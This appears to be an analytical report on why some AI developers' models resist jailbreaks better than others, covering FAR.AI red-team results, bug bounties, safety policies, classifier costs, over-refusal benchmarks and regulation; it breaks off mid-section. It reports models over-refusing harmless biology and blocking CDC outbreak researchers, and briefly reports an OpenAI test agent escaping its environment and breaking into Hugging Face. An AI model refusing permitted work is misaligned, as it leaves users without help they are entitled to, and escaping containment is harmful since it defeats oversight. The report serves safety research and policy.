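FAR.AI's private dealings with developers suggest that their priorities differ. Gleave said that his team sometimes reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak and is told that it is "not on our roadmap", while another developer, shown the same kind of output, calls it "P0", engineers' shorthand for a problem to fix before anything else.

He didn't say which companies gave these answers, so nobody can check whether the dismissive ones came from the developers whose models later did badly. He also said that a P0 at one company may be a P2 at another, and vice versa. That fits the view that companies worry about different things at least as well as the view that some companies don't worry.

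Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe how such differences arise. Each developer grades the severity of a reported jailbreak itself, often against an unpublished rubric. Developers listen to FAR.AI, an outside tester, but dispute its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular finding. They also have a reason to rate jailbreaks too low, because they like to announce that a model withstood outside testing. FAR.AI has the opposite incentive, because severe findings make its testing look more valuable.

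Gleave suspects that lack of staff plays a part too. Many safeguard teams have few resources, he said, and some harms may never have become top priorities. A team that knows the right technique still has to build a dataset for each new subject, and perhaps hire chemists to sort dangerous questions from ordinary ones. He added that he was speculating from outside the companies.

Google told WIRED in July 2026 that jailbreaks differ in severity. This is reasonable, because FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker more than a library would. Its expert reviewers also agreed less about the chemistry and explosives questions, where dangerous procedures overlap with those used in teaching and industry. A developer could sensibly give low priority to a jailbreak that only produces textbook material.

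However, this can't explain most of FAR.AI's result. Every model, including Gemini and Grok, had recognised almost all of the requests as harmful. An attack had to succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests to count as universal. Even one that worked on all 36 technical questions therefore had to work on at least 18 of the 36 openly harmful ones, where there is little doubt that a detailed answer is a failure.

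Gleave thinks developers "haven't tried that hard" on such requests. He also offered a kinder interpretation, that a developer may see little point in training a model to notice openly stated malice because any sensible attacker would rephrase the question. But he considers that a poor excuse as conversations get longer, because it is harder to hide the purpose of a whole project that includes questions about avoiding the police than the purpose of one question about a molecule.

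Google's reply also partly supports the priority view, because a company that thinks a type of jailbreak is minor will spend less on preventing it. The remaining dispute is whether the company's judgement is correct, and outsiders have little basis for deciding that. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

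### Inferring priorities from results

The priority argument can easily become circular. Someone observes that Grok is easy to jailbreak, concludes that SpaceXAI gives safeguards low priority, and then uses that low priority to explain why Grok is easy to jailbreak. Avoiding this requires a measure of priority that doesn't depend on how well the model resists jailbreaks.

The money, computing power and staff that each company devotes to safeguards would be the obvious measures of its priorities, but companies keep most of this secret. Outsiders can instead compare how companies handle jailbreak reports, what they promise in their safety policies, and what is publicly known about their safety teams.

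**Bug bounties.** A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading by a rubric they can't see. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 from anyone. It doesn't pay for these reports or require a non-disclosure agreement.

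Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content, neither of which let them describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

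SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Of the four companies FAR.AI tested, only the two whose models resisted its attacks have a jailbreak bounty. This is the closest match between a company's visible behaviour and its results, and it doesn't depend on FAR.AI's scores. But it doesn't prove that the companies' priorities came before their strong safeguards. A company with strong safeguards has more reason to invite attackers, since a bounty on a weak model would bring many valid claims. Bounties also improve safeguards by revealing flaws.

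A company's frontier safety policy should be its clearest statement of priorities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve of these policies, as they stood in December 2025, for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contained all nine. The policy of xAI, now SpaceXAI, contained six and lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

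The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards also differ:

- Anthropic's applied when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
- OpenAI's applies when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
- Google DeepMind's applies when a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".
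- Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios.
- xAI's policy relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, and describes them as measures that the company "may utilize".

OpenAI's threshold looks easier to reach than Google's or Meta's, because it doesn't require an estimate of the final damage or proof that the model's help is unique. Each developer decides whether its own model has reached the threshold. A company can therefore release a lightly protected model and still comply with its policy, if it judges that the model isn't dangerous enough to need more protection.

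The policies are poor predictors of robustness. Google DeepMind's policy had the same nine elements as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, yet Gemini did far worse than their models in FAR.AI's test. Whether a policy listed a threat didn't predict robustness in that domain either. OpenAI's policy did not list radiological or nuclear weapons among its tracked threats, yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in that domain. Google's and xAI's policies did list them, but Gemini and Grok were weak there.

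Developers' promises to pause are also a poor guide to how well their models resist jailbreaks. Sabina Nong led the evidence-gathering for a comparison of AI companies' safety practices. She told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain safeguard thresholds, but now considers pausing only if competitors do the same. Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges. Anthropic weakened its promise but still had one of the two most robust models in July.

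### A separate measure: the Future of Life Institute's index

Nong's comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is the broadest attempt to grade companies on what they do about safety. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, its staff used public documents and a 35-question survey to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

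The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, nearly four weeks before FAR.AI began testing, so the leaderboard can't have influenced the grades. The table compares these grades with the other public signs of priority and with FAR.AI's result.

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Policy elements, out of nine | Index score | Did FAR.AI find a universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
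| Anthropic | Private CBRN bounty, open cyber programme | 9 | 2.66 (C+) | No |
| OpenAI | Private CBRN bounty | 9 | 2.28 (C) | No |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback tools in its products | 9 | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | None according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | 9 | 1.32 (D+) | Not tested |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | 6 | 0.65 (F) | Yes |

The index ranks the four tested companies in the same order as FAR.AI did, with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, then Google, then SpaceXAI. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of four companies would agree one time in twelve. There are 24 possible orders, and two of them would have matched because FAR.AI couldn't separate Claude from GPT.

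The gaps between developers on the index don't match those in FAR.AI's test. On the index, OpenAI is closer to Google (0.27 points) than to Anthropic (0.38), and all three have the same C+ for risk assessment. In FAR.AI's test, the big gap is between OpenAI and Google. If the index measures priority at all, it explains Grok's poor result much better than Gemini's.

Some circularity also remains, because the index's domain on current harms includes scores on safety benchmarks, which measure results rather than effort. Leaving that domain out doesn't change the order of the four companies. A larger problem is that much of the index covers topics unrelated to jailbreaks, such as watermarks, military contracts and protection for whistleblowers, so a company could care a great deal about misuse and still lose points on those topics.

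**Safety teams.** The index's findings on teams and decision-making are more relevant to the question. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to release decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the threats the company tracks, but senior leaders can overrule it. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also asked for a way to audit whether Meta follows its own framework.

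Anthropic has a Head of Safeguards, Dave Orr, and a Frontier Red Team led by Logan Graham, both of whom Simon Willison (2026) mentioned on his technology blog. Job titles are weak evidence of influence or resources. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the head of a safeguards team has five staff or five hundred, or whether a reorganisation has strengthened the work or fragmented it.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, or verify what companies report. The problem is worst for xAI, which for the first time since the index began didn't answer the survey. xAI may have a safety team that outsiders can't see, but it publishes nothing about one and sent only an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons, so outsiders have little reason to assume the team exists.

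Sources conflict on Meta's bug bounties. The institute credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta explicitly excludes jailbreaks. Both could be true if the bounties cover other kinds of flaws. FAR.AI didn't test a Meta model, so Meta's case doesn't help show whether developers' priorities predict robustness.

### Why Google is the hard case

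SpaceXAI fits the priority view fairly well. It has the thinnest policy of the five companies, the lowest grades, no visible safety team and the weakest model in FAR.AI's test. Google is harder to explain this way, because several of its actions don't look like neglect.

FAR.AI's earlier update says that Google and OpenAI made fixes after FAR.AI reported problems, and that these helped make Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 safer. Google also helped develop Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. At the end of September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that operate while the model runs, enforcement against accounts, and a trusted-access programme.

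Delaying or restricting a release costs money, so it is better evidence of a developer's priorities than a policy document is. But it shows concern about misuse in general, not necessarily about jailbreaks. A company that limits a model to selected users has less need for it to resist jailbreaks, and might restrict access because its safeguards aren't ready.

Lack of resources can't explain Google's results either. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the three leading companies on the index might do well because they are American, or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest", but he declined to guess. Wealth and experience could help explain why SpaceXAI, a much younger AI developer, trails the others. But Google is richer than OpenAI and Anthropic and has worked on AI longer than either. It could have paid for the safeguards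 that its competitors built, but it didn't do so in time for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Low priority alone doesn't fully answer that question, because companies set priorities for reasons. Even Anthropic has a confidential programme for CBRN jailbreaks and an open one for cyber jailbreaks, though the flaws are similar. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

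## The view that strong defences cost too much

Safeguards use computing power, refuse some harmless requests and take up the time of skilled staff. The developer bears these burdens, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be victims of an attack. A company could take misuse seriously and still conclude that strong safeguards cost more than it can justify.

The cost of strong defences can explain why some developers protect their models better than others only if it differs between them. If Google would pay about what Anthropic pays for the same protection, the price can't be why Anthropic bought it and Google didn't. The view therefore requires that developers with weaker defences have less money, lose more from each refusal, or had to decide when safeguards were more expensive.

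### Computing power

Anthropic has published the most detailed cost figures. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the success rate of automated attacks as 86% without those classifiers and 4.4% with them.

The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty programme used classifiers as large as the model they guarded, and the later version cut costs by using smaller ones. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting an ordinary Claude model to act as the filter, which cost more and worked less well. They found that larger classifiers caught more attacks, so a developer that saves money with a smaller one gives up some protection.

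A surcharge of this size matters to a business. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on running its models. Adding 23.7% to that bill would cut its profit margin by about 12 percentage points, while adding 1% would cut it by half a point.

By January 2026 Anthropic had brought the overhead down to roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with the 2025 design as the baseline for computing cost:

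| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

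The last design costs about 3.5% as much as the first. If the first added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the last adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving. The last design's rate is based on a single case in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the old design's measured rate. But there is no sign that the last design protects less than the old one.

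Moving from the single classifier to the two-stage system cut the compute required by a factor of 5.4. Updating the classifier accounted for a factor of three and required no special knowledge of jailbreaks, so any developer that keeps improving its small models can expect a similar gain.

### Why two-stage screening is cheap

In a two-stage system, a cheap detector reads all traffic and an expensive one reads only what the first has flagged. The average cost per exchange is:

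cost = c1 + f × c2

Here c1 is the cost of the first detector, c2 the cost of the second, and f the share of traffic that the first passes on.

Suppose one answer from the main model costs 100 units and a good text classifier costs 20. Those two costs, the probe's cost, and the share of flagged traffic in the last row are invented. The other shares come from Cunningham and colleagues, as does the assumption that the small classifier costs a third as much as the larger one.

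| Design | c1 | f | c2 | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Small classifier first | 6.7 | 10% | 20 | 8.7 |
| Probe first | 0.01 | 5.5% | 20 | 1.1 |
| Probe first, a third of traffic flagged | 0.01 | 33% | 20 | 6.6 |

In the second row, the small classifier accounts for 6.7 of the 8.7 units, or 77%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share for their real system. Once the second stage handles only a tenth of the traffic, the first stage uses most of the remaining compute, which is why replacing the small classifier with a probe saves so much.

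Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much computation a probe needs for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The percentage also depends on which model the classifier protects. Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. If the classifier cost as much to run as the model it protects, the same two-stage system would add 5.5%. That increase could matter to a company that sells small models at low prices, but FAR.AI tested flagship models.

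If a third of a developer's traffic resembles an attack, the second stage has to process much more text and the cost rises sixfold, as the last row of the table shows. A biology filter stays cheap on most chatbots because biology questions make up a small part of their traffic, but a cyber filter may be expensive on a service with many programmers.

Extra computing power can also reduce needless refusals. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested sending the most doubtful cases to a second frontier model, and Gleave was cautiously optimistic. In the example, sending 0.5% of traffic to a judge that costs 100 units would raise the total cost from 1.1 to 1.6 units. Gleave added that some requests would stay ambiguous however long a model spent on them, unless it also had some information about the user's history.

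### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can make a model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse anything close to a dangerous topic. The prototype that withstood Anthropic's first bounty programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too much for a commercial product.

The improved 2025 version refused only 0.38 percentage points more conversations than Claude alone, or 19 more in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic said in its announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. But this version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to rules for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, false alarms affected about 1.74% of traffic. Covering more subjects therefore led to more refusals, which strengthens a developer's case for protecting only one or two.

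In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of production queries and the new one 0.050%, a reduction of about a third. Most of the progress since the 44% prototype had therefore come before the newest design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in 2026, but the first figure is an increase in refused conversations, and the second is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of real traffic.

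A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably justified. But an average over all users doesn't show how unevenly the refusals are distributed. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, the system would block 5% of those queries. That might lead a working biologist to cancel a subscription, even though someone who uses Claude to draft emails would never notice.

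Gleave ran into this problem when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments. The system treated this as a biology question and passed it to Opus, a weaker Claude model. He thinks developers are setting very wide safety margins around subjects that earn them little, and expects them to offer trusted-access programmes to the few customers who need more access. Passing the question to another model inconveniences the user less than a refusal, since the weaker model can still explain how to brew sake.

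SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures this trade-off more systematically. Its prompts, written by specialists with doctorates, fall into three tiers:

- Topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict.
- Risky research with legitimate uses, which it thinks only verified researchers should have access to.
- Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary, which any user should be able to ask.

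The "refuse" score is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses. The "permit" score is the share in the third tier that it answers. In autumn 2026, the scores of two models changed noticeably:

| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |
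| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | about 97% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | up to 99% |

These figures are the best evidence that protection has a drawback. Even after the improvement, Claude declined about 43% of the harmless prompts, while Grok answered nearly all of them, which would give a biology student an obvious reason to prefer Grok. Grok also answered about a fifth of the hazardous prompts without a jailbreak.

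The jump in Claude's score also shows that it had been refusing more harmless prompts than necessary. In one week the model began answering an extra 19% of the harmless prompts, while its refusals of hazardous ones barely changed. SecureBio found that the change came from the outer safeguards blocking fewer prompts, and Anthropic has said that it was reducing its classifiers' false alarms. So at least some of the earlier refusals added no protection that BioTIER could detect.

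BioTIER's questions are undisguised, though, so its results can't show whether the narrower margin made Claude easier to jailbreak. A wide margin may stop disguised requests even if it doesn't help against open ones. FAR.AI's July test came too early to settle this and didn't include Opus 5.5.

In an earlier change, Google also appears to have made Gemini much stricter about hazardous biology without making it noticeably less useful for harmless biology. While SecureBio was preparing its paper on the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 46% to 74%, almost entirely because of new blocks outside the model. Permit scores held steady across the models that SecureBio retested then.

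Some needless refusals do more harm than losing a subscriber. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A public-health agency in an outbreak is among the last users a biology safeguard should block. Yet the same article reported that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from Claude, as well as from ChatGPT and Gemini, within five turns of conversation.

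Defenders against cyberattacks have the same difficulty. In 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gleave, the investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the hosted models refused to help. If safeguards lead defenders to use less protected models, the company loses business and the public gets less of the safeguards' intended benefit.

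### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training, but this may make the model less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a rare measurement of that loss when it released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

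Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The loss looks modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33.3%, so removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the gain since that model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, according to Moonshot. Moonshot therefore gave up a lead over a direct competitor, and anyone who downloads its model still gets a capable hacking tool.

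Removing the hacking material seems to have left general programming ability intact. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores show that a developer can remove hacking material and still sell a competitive coding model. They don't measure how much the removal lowered Kimi's score, because the comparisons are with other companies' models.

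We can't infer much from Kimi about what the four companies in FAR.AI's test would give up for strong defences. Moonshot removed knowledge from Kimi because it can't put a classifier between users and a model they have downloaded. A developer that hosts its model can keep the knowledge for trusted customers and screen requests from everyone else. Removing data also limits what a model can do after a jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI measured how hard the jailbreak was to find.

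Filtering at the first and most expensive stage of training is a larger commitment. OpenAI did it for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Gleave thinks most developers avoid it because nobody wants to interfere with a stage that costs so much to repeat. Experiments on smaller models are affordable, however. He estimates that each training run would cost about $100,000 for a small model similar to Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and about $2 million for a model with 120 billion parameters.

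### People and time

Attacking a safeguard to find its flaws costs little by the standards of a frontier developer. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours that participants spent. FAR.AI's whole random search against Gemini cost roughly $5,000, so Google could have run it every week for a year for about $260,000.

Staff who can fix the flaws are harder to get. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, and it credits about half of them with work on infrastructure and monitoring. If all 29 had worked only on the defences for a year, at a hypothetical $1 million each, they would have cost $29 million. A large company can afford that, but the same engineers could have been making the next model faster or more capable. For a company short of engineers, losing that work may matter more than the salaries.

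Each new subject also needs its own dataset and experts. Chemistry is especially difficult because the names of many chemical weapons are public, while the sensitive knowledge is how to make them, which overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge. A small team with one set of experts would reasonably start with biology, where developers had made most of their early commitments.

Spending more speeds up this work only to a point. A team has to build a filter, let outsiders attack it, collect the failures and train again, and each round takes time however many people the company hires. Anthropic's two classifier papers appeared twelve months apart, which fits Gleave's estimate of about a year.

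### Whether Google could have paid

Google is richer than Anthropic and OpenAI, so cost can explain the difference in jailbreak resistance only if safeguards were worse value for money for Google than for them. This may be the case because Google has an enormous number of users. Even a small increase in the cost of each answer adds up across all of them, and those who use Gemini for free pay no subscription fees to cover it.

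But Anthropic and OpenAI also have free users, and Sharma and colleagues included them when they measured refusals. Google's size should also make the fixed costs easier to bear. If datasets, experts and engineers cost $30 million, a company with 50 million users spends 60 cents per user, while one with a billion spends 3 cents. And FAR.AI paid for access to Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API. Google could have put stronger filters on that paid service without changing its free products.

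Refusals might also hurt Google's business more than Anthropic's. A general consumer service has many students and hobbyists who ask harmless questions about chemistry, whereas a company that sells mainly to programmers loses little business by refusing such questions. This would explain why Anthropic accepted such wide margins. It is still conjecture, because the published figures cover refusals but not the customers who left because of them.

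The best argument for the cost view in Google's case is about timing. If safeguards take a year to mature, Google had to begin by about July 2025 to have them ready for FAR.AI's test. The published figure for a strong classifier system was then 23.7% more computing power, and Anthropic didn't publish the version that needs only 1% more until January 2026. A sensible manager in 2025 could have decided to wait because of the higher figure, and so not had mature safeguards in time for the test.

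This argument has two weaknesses. First, cheaper designs were already public in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI documents from that year that describe a fast topic filter followed by a more expensive check. Second, Anthropic faced the same high costs in 2025 and chose to spend the year reducing them. Its low costs in 2026 resulted partly from that decision, so they can't fully explain why Anthropic made it.

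Google had also already paid for part of the system, since SecureBio's retests show that the company was blocking hazardous biology requests outside the model by mid-2026. Extending such a system to chemistry or explosives takes new data, new experts and more testing, but the developer can reuse the machinery that intercepts requests. By then, covering another subject would probably have added little to computing costs, and the main expense would have been a specialist team's time.

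SpaceXAI's conduct fits this view somewhat better. Between early October and early November, Grok 4.7 refused fewer hazardous biology prompts because the company's outer safeguards blocked fewer of them. A company that considered refusals a serious drawback would make this kind of change. On BioTIER, the change did more harm than good, because Grok's refuse score fell by more than eight points and its permit score, already near 97%, could hardly rise. SpaceXAI may have made the change for other users, such as people whose harmless questions are nothing like SecureBio's.

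### Coding revenue and hacking

The cost of strong defences should matter most in cybersecurity. Gleave pointed out that many legitimate jobs for coding agents, which bring developers much of their revenue, look very similar to hacking. Someone who asks for help with a flaw in a program may want to repair it or exploit it, and the first half of the work is often the same. A developer loses some of its best customers if its coding agent refuses security work, whereas it loses almost no business by refusing to discuss fermentation.

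FAR.AI's results don't fit the view that lost revenue determines how well companies defend their models. If it did, companies would protect chemistry, radiological and nuclear topics first, because these bring in little revenue, and cyber last. Labenz raised this point with Gleave, saying he couldn't imagine that chemical questions brought in much money. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both Gemini and Grok in those low-revenue subjects, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose makers both sell coding agents, withstood every attack in cyber.

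Cyber protection still isn't cheap. Timm and colleagues used fixed attacks, and Gleave said that major cyber jailbreaks were still turning up despite developers' efforts. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be losing security customers to less restrictive models. But they accepted that cost in their most valuable market, while Google and SpaceXAI left gaps in subjects where stronger protection would have cost them very little revenue.

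## The view that laws and governments decide how much developers invest

On one view, developers invest in jailbreak resistance about as much as laws and officials push them to. Companies may spend too little on safeguards that mostly benefit outsiders until someone makes weak safeguards expensive, and on this view governments do that.

### Why a company left alone invests too little

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. If someone uses a jailbroken chatbot to help make a weapon, the developer still keeps the subscription fee because the harm falls on the victims. Competition makes this worse, as Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind, so all of them can end up spending less than they would if each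 could rely on the others to spend more too.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker who fails to jailbreak one model will probably try several more, until they give up, attract enough attention to get caught, or find one they can jailbreak. Public safety therefore depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can reach.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers each have a model that attackers use to cause $100 million of expected harm a year. Strong safeguards cost a developer $40 million a year and stop every attacker on its model, but 70% of those attackers move to a model that is still unprotected and do the same harm there.

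| Developers with strong safeguards | Expected harm per year | Harm prevented by the latest one to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | – |
| 1 | $370 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $340 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $310 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $0 | $310 million |

Together, the four developers spend $160 million and prevent $400 million of harm, even though each of the first three spends $40 million to prevent only $30 million.

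The developers' own incentives are weaker still. Suppose lawsuits and lost business make each developer bear 5% of the harm done with its own model. The first developer to add safeguards saves $5 million, and the last saves $15.5 million because attackers have by then switched to its model from the others. Neither amount covers the cost of the safeguards, so nobody invests. All four developers would invest if a law made them bear more than 40% of the harm, or if a rule required the safeguards.

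The example leaves out two factors. Switching takes effort and gives monitors more chances to notice an attacker, so the true figure may be well below 70%. Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because attackers would still have an unprotected model even if all four companies had perfect safeguards. The public benefit of protecting hosted models therefore depends on how much more capable they are than models anyone can download.

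This argument explains why the whole industry might invest too little, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI had strong safeguards by July 2026 while Google and SpaceXAI didn't. Government pressure could explain that difference only if it were stronger on some developers than on others.

### Duties to publish and duties to reach a standard

Most of the new rules on frontier AI require developers to publish what they do about misuse. Far fewer require models to be hard to jailbreak. Disclosure can embarrass a careless company, but the company can comply and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak.

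The European Union's AI Act comes closest to fitting this view. According to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate the risks. It doesn't specify which tests provide good evidence.

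In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that adds detail to the Act's requirements. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. But each company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable and has to justify them to the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

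Three US states have passed similar laws. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws would not cover a company that trained all its models with less computing power, however capable the models were.

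| Rule | Main duties relevant to jailbreaks | Maximum penalty | When penalties become possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test models adversarially, and assess and mitigate systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million | January 2026 |
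| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

By December 2026, only the EU's and California's rules could have led to a penalty, and neither could have had much effect on the models that FAR.AI tested in June and July. The EU couldn't yet impose fines. California's law had been in force for six months, but its largest penalty is one-fortieth of what safeguards cost in the example above. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in revenue.

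The state laws also leave out much of what FAR.AI tested. They focus on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but doesn't list conventional explosives. It covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude hacking that a person directs using a jailbroken model. It also excludes information that is already public in a similar form.

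Developers in Illinois will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the listed incidents involve actual injury or other harm. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm, the discovery doesn't appear to qualify.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an annual audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes as a significant step. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

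Even so, the auditor will judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means publishing an adequate framework and following it. The law doesn't require the auditor to try to jailbreak the model. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague policies, because a company that promises to block a specific class of attack could fail its audit if it fails to do so. A policy as loosely worded as xAI's contains very few promises that an auditor could find broken.

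### The June 2026 action against Fable and Mythos

The US government has punished a company over a jailbreak once, and it didn't use any of these laws. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

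The main events happened in this order:

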